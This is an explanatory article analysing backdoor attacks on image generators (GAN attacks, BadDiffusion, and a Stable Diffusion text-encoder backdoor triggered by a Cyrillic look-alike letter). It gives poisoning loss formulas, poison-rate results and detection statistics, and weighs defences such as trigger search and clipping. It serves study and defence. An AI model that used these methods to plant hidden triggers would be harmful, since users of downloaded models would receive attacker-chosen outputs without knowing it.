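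The yardstick comes from a different type of generator and may be too strict for small GANs. ReX lowered the FID on MNIST by 9%, although it hardly altered the pictures. The paper gives the average squared difference from the original generator's pictures as 0.005 in one place and 0.084 in another, both tiny for a total over 784 pixels. Pictures that similar should have almost the same FID, so the 9% drop is more likely to come from the scoring than from the backdoor. The MNIST scores therefore can't support fine comparisons.

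The Inception Score was even less informative. On CIFAR-10, TrAIL's score was slightly better than the clean model's, while its FID was worse.

### Balancing the objectives and choosing the trigger

Rawat and colleagues varied λ over several orders of magnitude. Larger values brought the triggered picture closer to the target but moved the ordinary pictures further from the original generator's. The trade-off was mild, and any λ between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack. The researchers attribute this to the size of the GANs, which have more than 2.3 million weights, and expect smaller models to need more careful tuning. The attacks on the VAE, which has only 195,000 weights, still worked with λ set to 1.

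The choice of trigger mattered more for some attacks than others. With a trigger of 100 zeros, TrAIL's FID on MNIST rose from 7.9 to 277.5, and a quality check would reject that generator at once. ReX was almost unaffected. ReD still reproduced the target, but its FID on CIFAR-10 rose to 56.0, about 9% above the clean model's. Sampling would be very unlikely to come near the all-zero trigger, even though each number is most likely to fall near zero, because a list of 100 random numbers almost always lies about 10 units from the all-zero point.

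The attacks also worked on larger models and other kinds of data. The researchers used ReX to backdoor StyleGAN with a stop sign and measured a change of just over 2% in the pixel values of 10,000 ordinary faces. They then backdoored WaveGAN, a generator of one-second piano clips, with a drum sound. ReD and ReX were about equal in specificity, reproducing the drum with distortions of 0.43 and 0.42, but ReD changed the ordinary clips far more than ReX did (3,029 versus 1.4).

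### How many samples a check would need

The search through a million pictures was more likely to find the target than most quality checks, because it compared every picture with the known target. Even so, for ReD and ReX, the nearest picture was about as far from the devil's face as the nearest one from a clean generator. TrAIL and BAAAN hid the target less well on CIFAR-10, where BAAAN's nearest picture was less than a third as far from the target as the clean generator's. Rawat and colleagues nevertheless report that none of the million pictures resembled the target. A user who didn't know the target would have had to recognise a strange picture without being able to compare it with the target.

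Let p be the chance that a single ordinary sample shows the target. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the 10,000 samples that BadDiffusion uses to compute each FID have about a 1% chance of including the target. The chance rises to 63% with a million samples and 95% with about three million. Viewing three million images at one per second would take about 35 days without a break.

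By the same arithmetic, if an inspector sees no target in n samples, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million samples with no target therefore rule out a p above about three in a million, but not a smaller one. This assumes the inspector would recognise the target.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent of the attacker's plans. Example code that comes with a generator may fix the random seed, so every user who runs it sees the same images. Rawat and colleagues advise users to secure their own source of random numbers. They also treat an unusual noise distribution as a warning sign, because gaps in it could keep ordinary samples away from the trigger.

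Researchers who test language models have the same problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that reliably measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples, since one sighting is not enough to estimate a rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) did better with importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause the event and then corrects for that bias. However, the researchers had chosen the rare output in advance, and a user who doesn't know the target can't steer the sampling towards it.

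Rare leaks can still matter once many people use a model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur regularly in public use. If an image service made ten million pictures a day with a generator that leaked its target once in a million pictures, it would produce about ten targets a day. With a leak rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the service would almost certainly never produce one.

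### An illustrative case for diffusion models

In BadDiffusion, a backdoor attack on diffusion models, Chou and colleagues centre triggered noise on the trigger's pixel values instead of on zero, so triggered and clean inputs form two clusters. Clean noise could activate the backdoor by accident if it fell close enough to the triggered cluster.

One of their triggers is a grey box of 14 × 14 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it affects 588 numbers. Suppose the box raises each of them by 0.5, an assumed figure equal to half the standard deviation of the noise. No single number would give the trigger away, since about 31% of clean values exceed 0.5 anyway. Over 588 numbers the shifts add up, and the distance between the centres of the two clouds is

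0.5 × √588 ≈ 12.1

A clean noise sample is closer to the triggered centre than to its own only if it strays more than half that distance, about 6.06 standard deviations, towards the triggered centre. The probability is about 7 in 10 billion. A check with 10,000 samples would have about a 7 in a million chance of including one, and would need about 4.5 billion samples for a 95% chance.

The halfway point is an assumption made for convenience. The network learns its own boundary, which may lie nearer to the clean noise or further from it, and may not be flat. Nobody has measured that boundary in this example, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If a third of the shift were enough to activate the backdoor, about 1 clean input in 38,000 would activate it, and a check with 10,000 samples would have a 23% chance of including one.

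The separation also depends on the size of the trigger. A box of 4 × 4 pixels with the same shift affects 48 numbers, and the centres are only 3.5 units apart. About 4% of clean noise would lie nearer the triggered centre. If the boundary were halfway between the centres, roughly one in 24 pictures generated from clean noise would be the target, and any user would notice. A small, faint trigger is therefore harder to keep separate from ordinary noise, and an attacker would need a stronger shift or a stricter boundary.

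### How FID dilutes a leak

Suppose the samples do include a few targets. The FID may still hardly change, and a single feature is enough to show why. With one feature, the FID adds the squared differences of the means and of the standard deviations. Assume that the feature has a variance of 0.5 in real pictures, that the generator matches it perfectly apart from the leak, and that the target lies 20 units from the mean. That is about 28 standard deviations away, so the target is a glaring outlier. Now let one picture in 1,000 be the target:

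- The mean moves by 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02, which adds 0.0004 to the distance.
- The variance rises from 0.5 to about 0.90, so the standard deviation rises from 0.707 to 0.948. The squared difference is about 0.058.

The distance rises by about 0.06 in total. If all the other features stayed the same and varied independently of this one, the whole FID would rise by that amount. With one target in 10,000 pictures, the rise would be about 0.0008.

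Whether a user could notice a 0.06 rise in FID depends on the model. The generators in Dufour and colleagues' main experiment had an average FID of 34.7, and the score varied by about 0.14 between fresh samples from the same generator, which is enough to hide the rise. With better settings, the average fell to 7.4 and the variation between samples to 0.027. A user could then begin to suspect a difference by comparing the model with its clean version, but not by comparing it with a separately trained copy, because scores varied by 0.05 between separate copies.

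Looking at the pictures works better than scoring them when a leak is this frequent. A batch of 10,000 would contain about ten copies of the target, and a simple search for near-identical pictures would probably find them.

FID can also miss much bigger faults. In *What FID Hides* (2026), researchers started with pictures of pure noise and adjusted them only until their feature means and covariances matched those of real photographs. These pictures had a lower FID than a separate set of real photographs, but a much worse score on another measure, which the paper calls ZID.

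### Inspections that found the backdoor

A million ordinary samples had not exposed the backdoored generators, but Rawat and colleagues had more success when they searched for the trigger directly. Their program started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to bring the generator's output closer to a suspected target, with five fresh starts. On the clean MNIST GAN, the closest it got to the devil's face was a squared distance of 821. It reached 0.002 on the ReD version, 0.08 on BAAAN and 0.10 on TrAIL, recovering the picture almost perfectly in all three cases.

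The search failed on the ReX versions of both GANs. On MNIST it got no closer than 816, about the same as on the clean model. The researchers suspect that the separation between the original units and the added ones gives the program no useful direction for adjusting the numbers. The search worked on the ReX version of the VAE, a much smaller model.

ReX, by contrast, leaves large blocks of zeros in the weight matrices of the expanded layers, because the added units do not interact with the original ones. An inspector can see these blocks without generating any images. Inspecting the weights also exposes a hidden second generator. In the experiments on small models, inspecting the weights and searching for the target would together have caught every attack, but neither was enough alone.

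The backdoor in StyleGAN was harder to detect. The ReX version has about 4.7 million extra weights, 18% of the original size, but their structure looks normal. Rawat and colleagues think the only way to find that backdoor would be to search for the target, which requires some idea of what the target might be. Without one, an inspector can look for inputs that produce pictures far from the average, but the successful searches in the table of results all used the actual target image, the devil's face. Later researchers built detectors for diffusion models that do not need the target.

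A user can also try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. In one layer of each backdoored MNIST GAN, Rawat and colleagues switched off the half of the units that were least active on ordinary noise. This spoiled the target in every case except BAAAN and left the ordinary digits largely intact. They also trained a fresh copy of each generator to imitate its ordinary pictures, without showing it the trigger. The copies' triggered pictures were far from the devil's face, with distortions between 980 and 2,314. The ordinary digits also changed, by a squared distance of 12 to 24, compared with only 0.11 when ReD planted the backdoor.

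## BadDiffusion: measuring both aims as the poison rate rises

BadDiffusion, which used the eyeglasses trigger and the cat target, retrains a finished diffusion model with an altered loss. This loss, like those in the GAN attacks, has one term for utility and another for specificity. Chou and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 90% of the training pictures and measured utility and specificity at each rate.

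### The two loss terms

The attacker first picks some of the training pictures at random to poison, and the poison rate is their share of the whole set. The other pictures stay clean and get the ordinary diffusion loss, where ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it:

clean loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

For a poisoned picture, the program pastes the trigger onto it to make a new picture, r. It then mixes r with the target, y, and some noise:

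x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

At step 1 the mixture is almost entirely the target. By step 1,000 the target has faded out, leaving r under heavy noise. The loss for this mixture is

poisoned loss = ‖ε + cₜ · r − ε̂(x′ₜ, t)‖²

The network therefore has to estimate the noise plus a fraction cₜ of r. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, this fraction grows from about 0.005 at step 1 to about 0.5 at step 1,000.

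The extra term lets the attacker leave the sampling code unchanged. At every step, that code subtracts part of the network's estimate from the picture. When the estimate includes some of r, the code also removes about 1% of r at the noisiest step and less at later ones, leaving the target at the end. In their conference slides, *BadDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho describe the term as removing the face and the eyeglasses. They label the clean loss "High Utility" and the poisoned loss "High Specificity".

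Chou and colleagues weight r by 1 − √ᾱₜ when they define the process but by √(1 − ᾱₜ) in the loss. At step 500 the first weight is 0.72 and the second is 0.96, though both are close to 1 by step 1,000.

The network receives only the noisy mixture and the step number, with no label marking an example as clean or poisoned, but these inputs are usually enough to distinguish the two. At the noisiest step, clean and poisoned mixtures form separate clusters if the trigger is large and strong enough, so the network can learn a different response to each. Both responses depend on the same weights, so learning one can interfere with the other.

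The poison rate sets the balance between the two aims, much like λ in the GAN attacks. At 5%, one training example in 20 contributes to the poisoned loss, and at 90%, nine in ten do. A low rate leaves more of the training for ordinary pictures. It doesn't help to hide the attack, because this attacker runs the whole training process and the user never sees the data.

### The experiments

Chou and colleagues started with two public models from Google. One generates 32 × 32 pixel images like those in CIFAR-10, and the other generates 256 × 256 pixel faces like those in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. They fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the face model for 100.

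The CIFAR-10 experiments combined two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, with five targets. Two targets copy the trigger pattern, one in the same place and one shifted towards the upper left. The other three are a shoe, a hat and a simple pattern called "corner". Testing each combination at seven poison rates gives 70 backdoored settings. The CIFAR-10 fine-tuning results are averages of three runs, while each face result comes from one run.

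Each score uses 10,000 generated pictures, and the FID compares them with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. The results for the grey box and the hat are below.

| Poison rate | FID | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.000012 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 9.14 | 0.000006 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.000015 | 1.00 |
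| 70% | 11.97 | 0.000008 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.000010 | 1.00 |

The baseline is the clean model's MSE of 0.241, which measures how far the hat is from the images that a model with no backdoor generates from the same triggered noise.

At 20% poison, the backdoored model reproduces the hat almost exactly, and its FID is 40% lower than the clean model's. A user choosing between the two models by FID would pick the backdoored one. Raising the poison rate further barely improves the hat and slowly makes the ordinary pictures worse.

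### Is a 5% poison rate enough?

Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough for an effective backdoor in most of their settings. The hat results don't fit that conclusion well. At 5%, the MSE is still about two thirds of the clean model's, and the SSIM is only 0.31, where 1 would be an exact match.

An average MSE of 0.158 could mean that every triggered picture is a poor version of the hat, or that some are perfect and the rest are ordinary pictures. Suppose each picture either matches the target exactly or is as far from it as a clean model's. The share of successes would then be

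1 − 0.158 ÷ 0.241 ≈ 34%

If the successes have an SSIM of 1 and the failures have an SSIM near 0, the average SSIM should also be about 0.34, and the measured value is 0.31. The same calculation for the other nine settings at 5% poison gives success rates between 32% and 70%, all within 11 points of the measured SSIM. At 10% poison, it gives 97% for the hat, the same as the SSIM. The all-or-nothing reading is therefore plausible, but only counting the individual pictures could confirm it. The failures could also be concentrated in one or two of the three runs.

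On that reading, a backdoor trained at a 5% poison rate works between a third and two thirds of the time, depending on the setting. That may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but it is much less reliable than the backdoored face generator the paper describes, which "will always generate the target output". At 10%, all ten settings have an SSIM of at least 0.92. In their slides, Chou and colleagues give the required rate as 5–10%, which is closer to their data.

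Some of their other results show when 5% is enough:

- **Longer training.** They also trained the network from scratch for 400 epochs. At 5% poison, the MSE for the hat fell to 0.000003. The FID was 18.01, about 21% worse than the public model's, so the more reliable backdoor came with worse ordinary pictures.
- **A larger trigger.** Enlarging the grey box from 14 × 14 pixels to 18 × 18 raised the SSIM at 5% from 0.31 to 0.94.
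- **Luck.** A separate set of results follows the 5% hat model through its training. It ends with an MSE of 0.074 and an SSIM of 0.67, about twice as good as in the table above, although the settings are the same.

Shrinking the box to 4 × 4 pixels reduced the SSIM to 0.03, so the backdoor had hardly formed. The FID was 7.90, slightly better than with the larger boxes, so there is no sign of the hat leaking into ordinary pictures on a large scale, even though noise with such a small trigger overlaps with clean noise. With 95% of the examples clean, the network seems to have learned to produce ordinary pictures from the overlapping noise.

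The required training time is also less certain than Chou and colleagues imply. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that 10 epochs were enough for the hat at 20% poison, and their results supported this, with an MSE of 0.0017 and an SSIM of 0.99. They repeated the statement in the later version, but reported an MSE of 0.084 and an SSIM of 0.61 for the same setting. Ten epochs were enough at 50% poison, where the SSIM in the later version is above 0.99.

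### Where picture quality breaks down

The hat target damages utility somewhat at a 90% poison rate, and other targets damage it much more. The next table gives the FID of ordinary pictures for four combinations of trigger and target.

| Poison rate | Grey box, corner | Grey box, shoe | Stop sign, corner | Stop sign, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.83 | 14.83 | 14.83 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 9.92 | 8.22 | 8.83 | 8.32 |
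| 10% | 10.98 | 8.41 | 7.83 | 7.57 |
| 20% | 12.86 | 8.13 | 8.35 | 8.17 |
| 30% | 14.78 | 8.19 | 8.08 | 7.77 |
| 50% | 20.10 | 8.42 | 8.14 | 7.77 |
| 70% | 28.52 | 9.01 | 7.85 | 7.83 |
| 90% | 55.42 | 12.25 | 7.98 | 7.77 |

With the grey box and the corner target, the FID is back to the clean model's level at 30% poison and almost four times as high at 90%. A user who knew the typical FID of clean models of this kind would reject the 90% model. But an attacker has no reason to release that model, because the MSE is already down to 0.00015 at 20% poison.

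With the stop sign, FID stayed between 7.2 and 8.0 across all five targets, even at 90% poison. Only 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures are still clean at that rate, so a shortage of clean pictures cannot by itself explain the breakdown with the grey box.

Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training collapse more easily. The target also matters, since the grey box did far less harm with the shoe than with the corner pattern. The researchers think colourful or complex targets keep the network from fitting the backdoor too closely. Both ideas fit the results, but two triggers and five targets are too few to show which features of a pattern matter. The stop sign, for example, differs from the grey box in colour, shape and outline.

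The face generator also maintained its image quality. With the eyeglasses trigger, its FID was 8.43 before the attack and 7.43, 7.25 and 7.51 at poison rates of 20%, 30% and 50%. The MSE fell from 0.0033 at 20% to 0.000017 at 50%.

### Why the backdoored model beats the clean one

Most of the backdoored models have a better FID than the clean model, most likely because they had more training. The clean model in the tables is the public model as downloaded, while each backdoored model was trained for another 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the backdoor with the effect of the extra training.

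The public model had plenty of room to improve. Its FID on CIFAR-10 was 14.83 here, while Ho and colleagues reported 3.17 for the same type of model. Differences in scoring probably don't explain the whole gap.

The scores during training also suggest that the extra epochs improved the FID. For the hat at 5% poison, the FID was 16.85 after 10 epochs, then 14.94, 12.27, 10.99 and 8.65 after 50. The backdoored model scored worse than the original after 10 epochs and much better after 50, and neither result isolates the backdoor's effect.

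A fair control is the same public model, fine-tuned for just as long on only clean pictures. Chou and colleagues trained one and reported its FID as about 28.59. They describe this as better than the clean model, which contradicts the clean model's FID of 14.83, since a lower FID is better.

The number comes from the first version of the paper, in which Chou and colleagues computed each FID from 2,048 generated pictures instead of 10,000. The clean model scored 34.62 in that version, so the control's 28.59 was an improvement. For the later version they scored the models again with 10,000 pictures, which lowered all the FIDs in the tables, but they left the control's score unchanged. The published conference paper doesn't give a new score for the control.

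The first version can still answer the question, because there the control and the backdoored models have scores from the same procedure.

| Model, scored on 2,048 pictures | FID | Compared with the public model | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 34.62 | – | 21% worse |
| Control, clean fine-tuning | 28.59 | 17% better | – |
| Grey box, hat, 5% | 29.09 | 16% better | 2% worse |
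| Grey box, hat, 10% | 29.29 | 15% better | 2% worse |
| Grey box, hat, 20% | 30.13 | 13% better | 5% worse |
| Grey box, corner, 20% | 32.48 | 6% better | 14% worse |
| Stop sign, hat, 20% | 28.77 | 17% better | 1% worse |

All four grey-box models in the table are better than the public model but worse than the control, so the grey-box backdoor appears to improve utility only when the public model is the baseline.

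The stop sign gives better results. Its 35 models, covering all the targets and poison rates, have FIDs between 27.98 and 29.11, and their average of 28.54 is practically the same as the control's 28.59. The control is only one figure, so small differences from it mean little, but there is no sign that the stop-sign backdoor lowers picture quality.

The percentages in the table are probably too small, because using only 2,048 pictures greatly inflates FID. The public model's score fell by almost 20 points when the researchers used 10,000. The control's later score is missing, but it can be estimated from the seven stop-sign settings that scored within 0.05 of its 28.59 in the first version. Their later scores range from 7.5 to 8.1 and average 7.8.

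If the control would also have scored about 7.8, the hat models at 5% to 20% poison are 0.7 to 1.1 points worse than the control. The corner model at 20% is about five points worse, although it looks two points better than the public model. This is a rough estimate, but a user who had the control could easily detect a five-point difference.

Users who download a model don't have a control fine-tuned on clean pictures, and the corner model at a 20% poison rate would pass a comparison with the advertised score or with another public model. Researchers can run the control, and without it, a claim that a backdoor preserves or improves utility is hard to assess. The face model's score improved from 8.43 to 7.43 after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, but the face experiments also lack a score for a model fine-tuned on clean pictures.

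The starting model affects such comparisons, as a later attack on consistency models shows. These relatives of diffusion models can make a picture in a single step. *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?* (2024) started some training runs from a diffusion model and others from a finished consistency model. In the runs that started from the finished consistency model, ordinary pictures did not visibly change as training went on. Like BadDiffusion, the paper measured utility with FID and specificity with MSE, but it used 50,000 generated pictures per FID, so its scores cannot be compared with the BadDiffusion figures.

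Training a backdoored generator further on clean data improves its pictures but may not remove the backdoor. In *Elijah*, An and colleagues (2023) used 10% of the clean data to fine-tune a BadDiffusion model with the stop-sign trigger and the hat target. The attack success rate stayed close to 100%. A user who downloads such a model and continues training it on clean pictures could therefore end up with a better FID and a working backdoor.

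### Faster samplers weaken the backdoor

Specificity depends on both the model's weights and how the user runs the model. Many users replace the standard 1,000-step procedure with faster samplers that use the same network. Chou and colleagues tested DDIM with 50 steps, and DPM-Solver and DPM-Solver++ with 20 steps each, on models with 10% poison and the stop-sign trigger.

The ordinary pictures were still better than the public model's. With the stop sign as both trigger and target, the FIDs were 10.72, 9.32 and 10.22, compared with 16.3, 13.0 and 13.1 for the public model with the same samplers. This comparison also lacks the fine-tuned control.

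The backdoor mostly stopped working with faster samplers. This model's MSE was 0.009 with the standard sampler but about 0.13 with the faster ones, close to the 0.148 of a model with no backdoor. For the corner target, the MSE with the faster samplers was between 0.113 and 0.114, slightly above the background figure of 0.106, so the triggered pictures were no closer to the target than a clean model's.

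This is partly because the attacker chose the fraction cₜ in the loss so that the standard sampler would remove the right amount of r at each step. Other samplers combine the network's estimate with the picture in different proportions, so they remove the wrong amount. Chou and colleagues expect a different correction term to restore the effect, so a fast sampler isn't a dependable defence.

A published specificity score therefore applies only to the sampler used to measure it. An evaluator who tested this model only with DDIM would find that the backdoor works poorly, even though it would work well for someone who then used the standard sampler.

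The researchers also tested their models on inpainting, in which a model repairs a damaged picture. They blurred pictures or cut out lines or boxes, then had a model with the stop-sign trigger restore them. It repaired ordinary pictures but produced the corner target when the picture contained the trigger. A trigger in a picture that a user supplies can thus activate the backdoor, without the user having to sample unusual noise.

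### Clipping the intermediate pictures

Chou and colleagues accidentally found a simple countermeasure. The pixel values of a finished picture lie between −1 and 1, but during sampling they often fall outside that range. If the program clips the values after every step, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1, the backdoor becomes much weaker.

The table gives the results for the grey box trigger and the corner target. The FID at a 90% poison rate differs slightly from the 55.42 in the main sweep.

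| Poison rate | MSE, unclipped | MSE, clipped | SSIM, unclipped | SSIM, clipped | FID, unclipped | FID, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.106 | 0.079 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 14.83 | 14.31 |
| 20% | 0.00015 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 12.86 | 12.99 |
| 50% | 0.00002 | 0.039 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 20.10 | 19.85 |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 0.013 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 55.23 | 53.35 |

At 20% poison, clipping raised the MSE more than 300-fold but changed the FID by only 1%. The trigger produces a near-perfect target without clipping and usually fails to do so with it, but a user checking the generator would measure FID and find almost no difference between the two versions.

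Clipping changed the sampling a lot, because about a third of the values in ordinary noise lie outside the range from −1 to 1 and clipping alters many of them in the early steps. The clean model's pictures still came out slightly better. The researchers hypothesize that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and steers the process back towards ordinary pictures, but they did not work out the mechanism.

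Clipping leaves the backdoor partly working. With clipping, the 20% model's pictures have an SSIM of 0.33 with the corner target, compared with 0.07 for a clean model's. Either some triggered inputs still produce the target or many produce something partly like it. Clipping also works less well at higher poison rates. At 90%, the SSIM with clipping is 0.77, so much of the target comes through, although Chou and colleagues call clipping effective in their slides however high the rate is. This matters less in practice because the 90% model's ordinary pictures are too poor for an attacker to release it.

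Anyone who uses the clipping results should check them against each other, because a few entries are almost certainly misprints:

- For the clean model and the hat target, the later version gives an MSE of 14.3 with clipping. Two pixels between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the squared difference cannot exceed 4. The first version has 0.174.
- For the hat at 90% poison, the later version gives the same MSE, 0.0000074, with and without clipping. The SSIM is 0.41 with clipping and 1.00 without, and pictures that match the target almost perfectly pixel by pixel cannot have an SSIM of 0.41. The first version has an MSE of 0.084 for the clipped pictures.
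- The first version has its own mistake. Its column headings have "with" and "without" clipping the wrong way round, so clipping appears to make the backdoor work. The figures labelled "with" match those from the main sweep, which had no clipping.

None of these errors changes the finding for the corner target at a 20% poison rate, where the MSE and SSIM agree and both versions of the paper have similar figures. Chou and colleagues warn that clipping may not work against an attacker who plans for it.

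## Backdoored text encoders: damage that average scores hide

BadDiffusion retrains the network that removes the noise. An attacker can instead alter a text-to-image model's text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, and leave the rest of the model as its developers published it.

### What the text encoder does

Stable Diffusion splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored list of numbers for each one. The text encoder then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding tokens, and the resulting lists form the prompt's embedding. The denoising network uses this embedding at every step to guide its estimate of the noise.

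Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, the model behind the CLIP score. CLIP gives prompts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so the embedding of "a grayscale photo of a cat" is close to that of "a black and white photo of a cat". The denoising network receives the prompt only as an embedding, so if the encoder turns a prompt for a boat into the embedding of a prompt for a cat, the network will generate a cat.

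### A look-alike letter as the trigger

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) used this dependence to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their usual trigger was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks like the Latin "o" but has a different character code, so the tokenizer treats it differently. In their opening example, changing one letter in a prompt for a boat on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. A user could insert such a letter unknowingly by pasting a prompt from a website or using a tool that rewrites prompts.

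The backdoor can replace the whole prompt with the attacker's, or add one attribute, such as a style. To plant it, the attacker makes two copies of the encoder, keeps one fixed and trains the other to minimise

loss = utility loss + β × backdoor loss

The utility loss is low when the trained copy of the text encoder gives ordinary captions the same embeddings as the fixed copy does. The backdoor loss is low when the trained copy gives a triggered caption the embedding that the fixed copy gives the attacker's prompt. The training needs only text, and training one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor.

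The table shows how β affected ordinary use when the backdoor replaced the whole prompt. Struppek and colleagues normally set β to 0.1.

| Encoder | FID | Similarity to the clean encoder | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.05 | 1.00 | 69.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 17.54 | 0.98 | 69.2% |
| β = 1 | 16.85 | 0.98 | 69.0% |
| β = 5 | 16.39 | 0.90 | 65.8% |
| β = 10 | 140.91 | 0.40 | 8.8% |

The FID uses pictures generated from 10,000 captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The similarity is the average cosine between the clean and backdoored encoders' embeddings of the same ordinary captions. For the last column, the researchers paired each text encoder with CLIP's unaltered image encoder and used the two to label photographs.

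At the normal setting, all three scores are close to the clean encoder's. At β = 5 the FID is the best in the table, although the embeddings have moved noticeably and the labelling accuracy has fallen by four points. A model can produce images that don't match their prompts and still have a good FID if the images look realistic.

### Testing prompts near the target

All of these scores are averages over a wide range of subjects. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, instead tested prompts close to the attacker's target. They used Struppek and colleagues' method to plant a backdoor that adds a black-and-white style, then gave the model prompts without the trigger. For example, the backdoored model made a colour picture when given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat".

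Here the user asks for the style and doesn't get it, so the failure counts as a loss of utility. A false trigger would be the opposite, with the model producing the target style when nobody asked for it.

Chen and Zhu built their test from 20 subjects, such as a woman, a bridge and a robot. They combined each subject with six descriptions of the target style, including "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo", to get 120 prompts. For the 120 controls, they combined the same subjects with six neutral descriptions, such as "studio photo". They ran every prompt through the clean and backdoored models with the same random seed, so both models started from the same noise and differed only in the encoder.

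Their first measure, the semantic drift score, compares the two encoders' embeddings of a prompt x:

drift = 1 − cos(f(x), f′(x))

Here f(x) is the clean encoder's embedding and f′(x) is the backdoored one's. The score is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Struppek and colleagues had averaged the same cosine over general captions, and their similarity of 0.98 is an average drift of 0.02. Chen and Zhu's test is new mainly in its choice of prompts.

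The second measure is the change in CLIP score when the backdoored model replaces the clean one. An unaltered copy of CLIP compares each model's picture with the prompt. Chen and Zhu use the plain cosine similarity, without the factor of 2.5, so a good match scores about 0.3.

| Target of the backdoor | Mean drift, relative to controls | Test of CLIP changes against controls |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times | t = −3.61, p < 0.001 |
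| Blurry style | 3.17 times | – |
| Dog | 1.50 times | t = 0.21, p = 0.83 |

The CLIP scores are more useful than the drift ratios for judging the harm to users. A drift ratio doesn't show how far the embeddings moved, because two tiny numbers can give the same ratio as two large ones. The CLIP scores of some prompts near the black-and-white target fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of their value, while those of the controls barely changed.

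Chen and Zhu contrast this with earlier work, which they say found only a small average fall, from about 0.30 to 0.28. But they are comparing the worst prompts with an average, and it is unclear where the earlier figures come from. The CLIP scores in Struppek and colleagues' paper measure specificity, because they compare triggered pictures with the attacker's prompt. Those scores are slightly higher for the backdoored model (0.308) than for a clean model given that prompt directly (0.303). A general fall of 0.02 would also be hard to reconcile with Chen and Zhu's own controls, which hardly changed.

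### How strong is the evidence?

The t value is the difference between the two groups' average changes, divided by the standard error of that difference. With 120 prompts per group and one score for each, a t of −3.61 means the averages differ by about 0.47 standard deviations. If the changes follow bell curves of similar width, a randomly chosen black-and-white prompt would do worse than a randomly chosen control about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the backdoor had no effect. The damage is real on this test but uneven, and many black-and-white prompts would still work.

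The p-value probably overstates the certainty. The test treats the 120 prompts as independent, but "black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo" differ only in their hyphens, and each subject appears six times.

The controls also leave two other explanations open. The first is that a CLIP score can easily fall when a prompt names a style and the picture lacks it, whereas colour and grey pictures both satisfy "studio photo". Prompts for an unrelated style, such as watercolour, would be a stricter control. The second is that fine-tuning of any kind causes some of the damage. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captioned images, the kind of control that the BadDiffusion tables lacked, but they tested it only on general prompts. Testing it on the black-and-white prompts would show how much of the damage this explains.

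Average scores showed no sign of damage for the dog target. Chen and Zhu argue that the backdoor still harmed results on the most vulnerable prompts, but their figures give this little support. At the 5% quantile, the point below which the worst 5% of changes lie, the loss was 0.026 for dog-related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated prompts. At the 1% quantile, the loss was slightly smaller for dog-related prompts (0.0415) than for unrelated ones (0.0423). If each group again had 120 prompts, the 1% quantile depends on only one or two of them.

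### Why the damage gathers around a style

Chen and Zhu explain the damage as a local distortion of the embedding space. They took a prompt x₀, swapped its style description for similar ones to get neighbours xᵢ, and computed the average of

‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ ÷ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x₀)‖

where Δf(x) = f′(x) − f(x) is the shift that the backdoor causes. A high value means that a small change in wording makes a large difference to the shift. The values were higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls. The shifts there also varied mainly along a few directions instead of scattering evenly.

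The researchers suggest that a style, which can apply to any subject, corresponds to a direction that many prompts share, so a backdoor that disturbs that direction affects all those prompts. A concept such as "dog" occupies a more compact region, so changes there affect fewer prompts. The researchers tested only two styles and one object, too few to establish a general rule.

The training procedure suggests a simpler explanation, which may apply alongside the first. The utility loss protects ordinary captions on average. Struppek and colleagues used 128 clean captions in each training step. If 0.5% of captions concerned the target style, a step would include fewer than one of them on average. Training would then do little to protect that style, while the backdoor loss kept pulling other prompts towards it. A general quality check has the same weakness, because it also averages over captions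 that rarely mention the target.

### How an average hides a loss of 0.10

Suppose that 0.5% of the prompts in a test concern the target style, that each of them loses 0.10 and that the others are unaffected. The average CLIP score falls by

0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005

An average of 0.3000 would become 0.2995. This is a pessimistic case, since 0.10 was the loss for the worst prompts in Chen and Zhu's test. If the average loss near the target were 0.01, the overall score would fall by only 0.00005. Rare faults also have little effect on FID, as the earlier example of a leaking generator showed.

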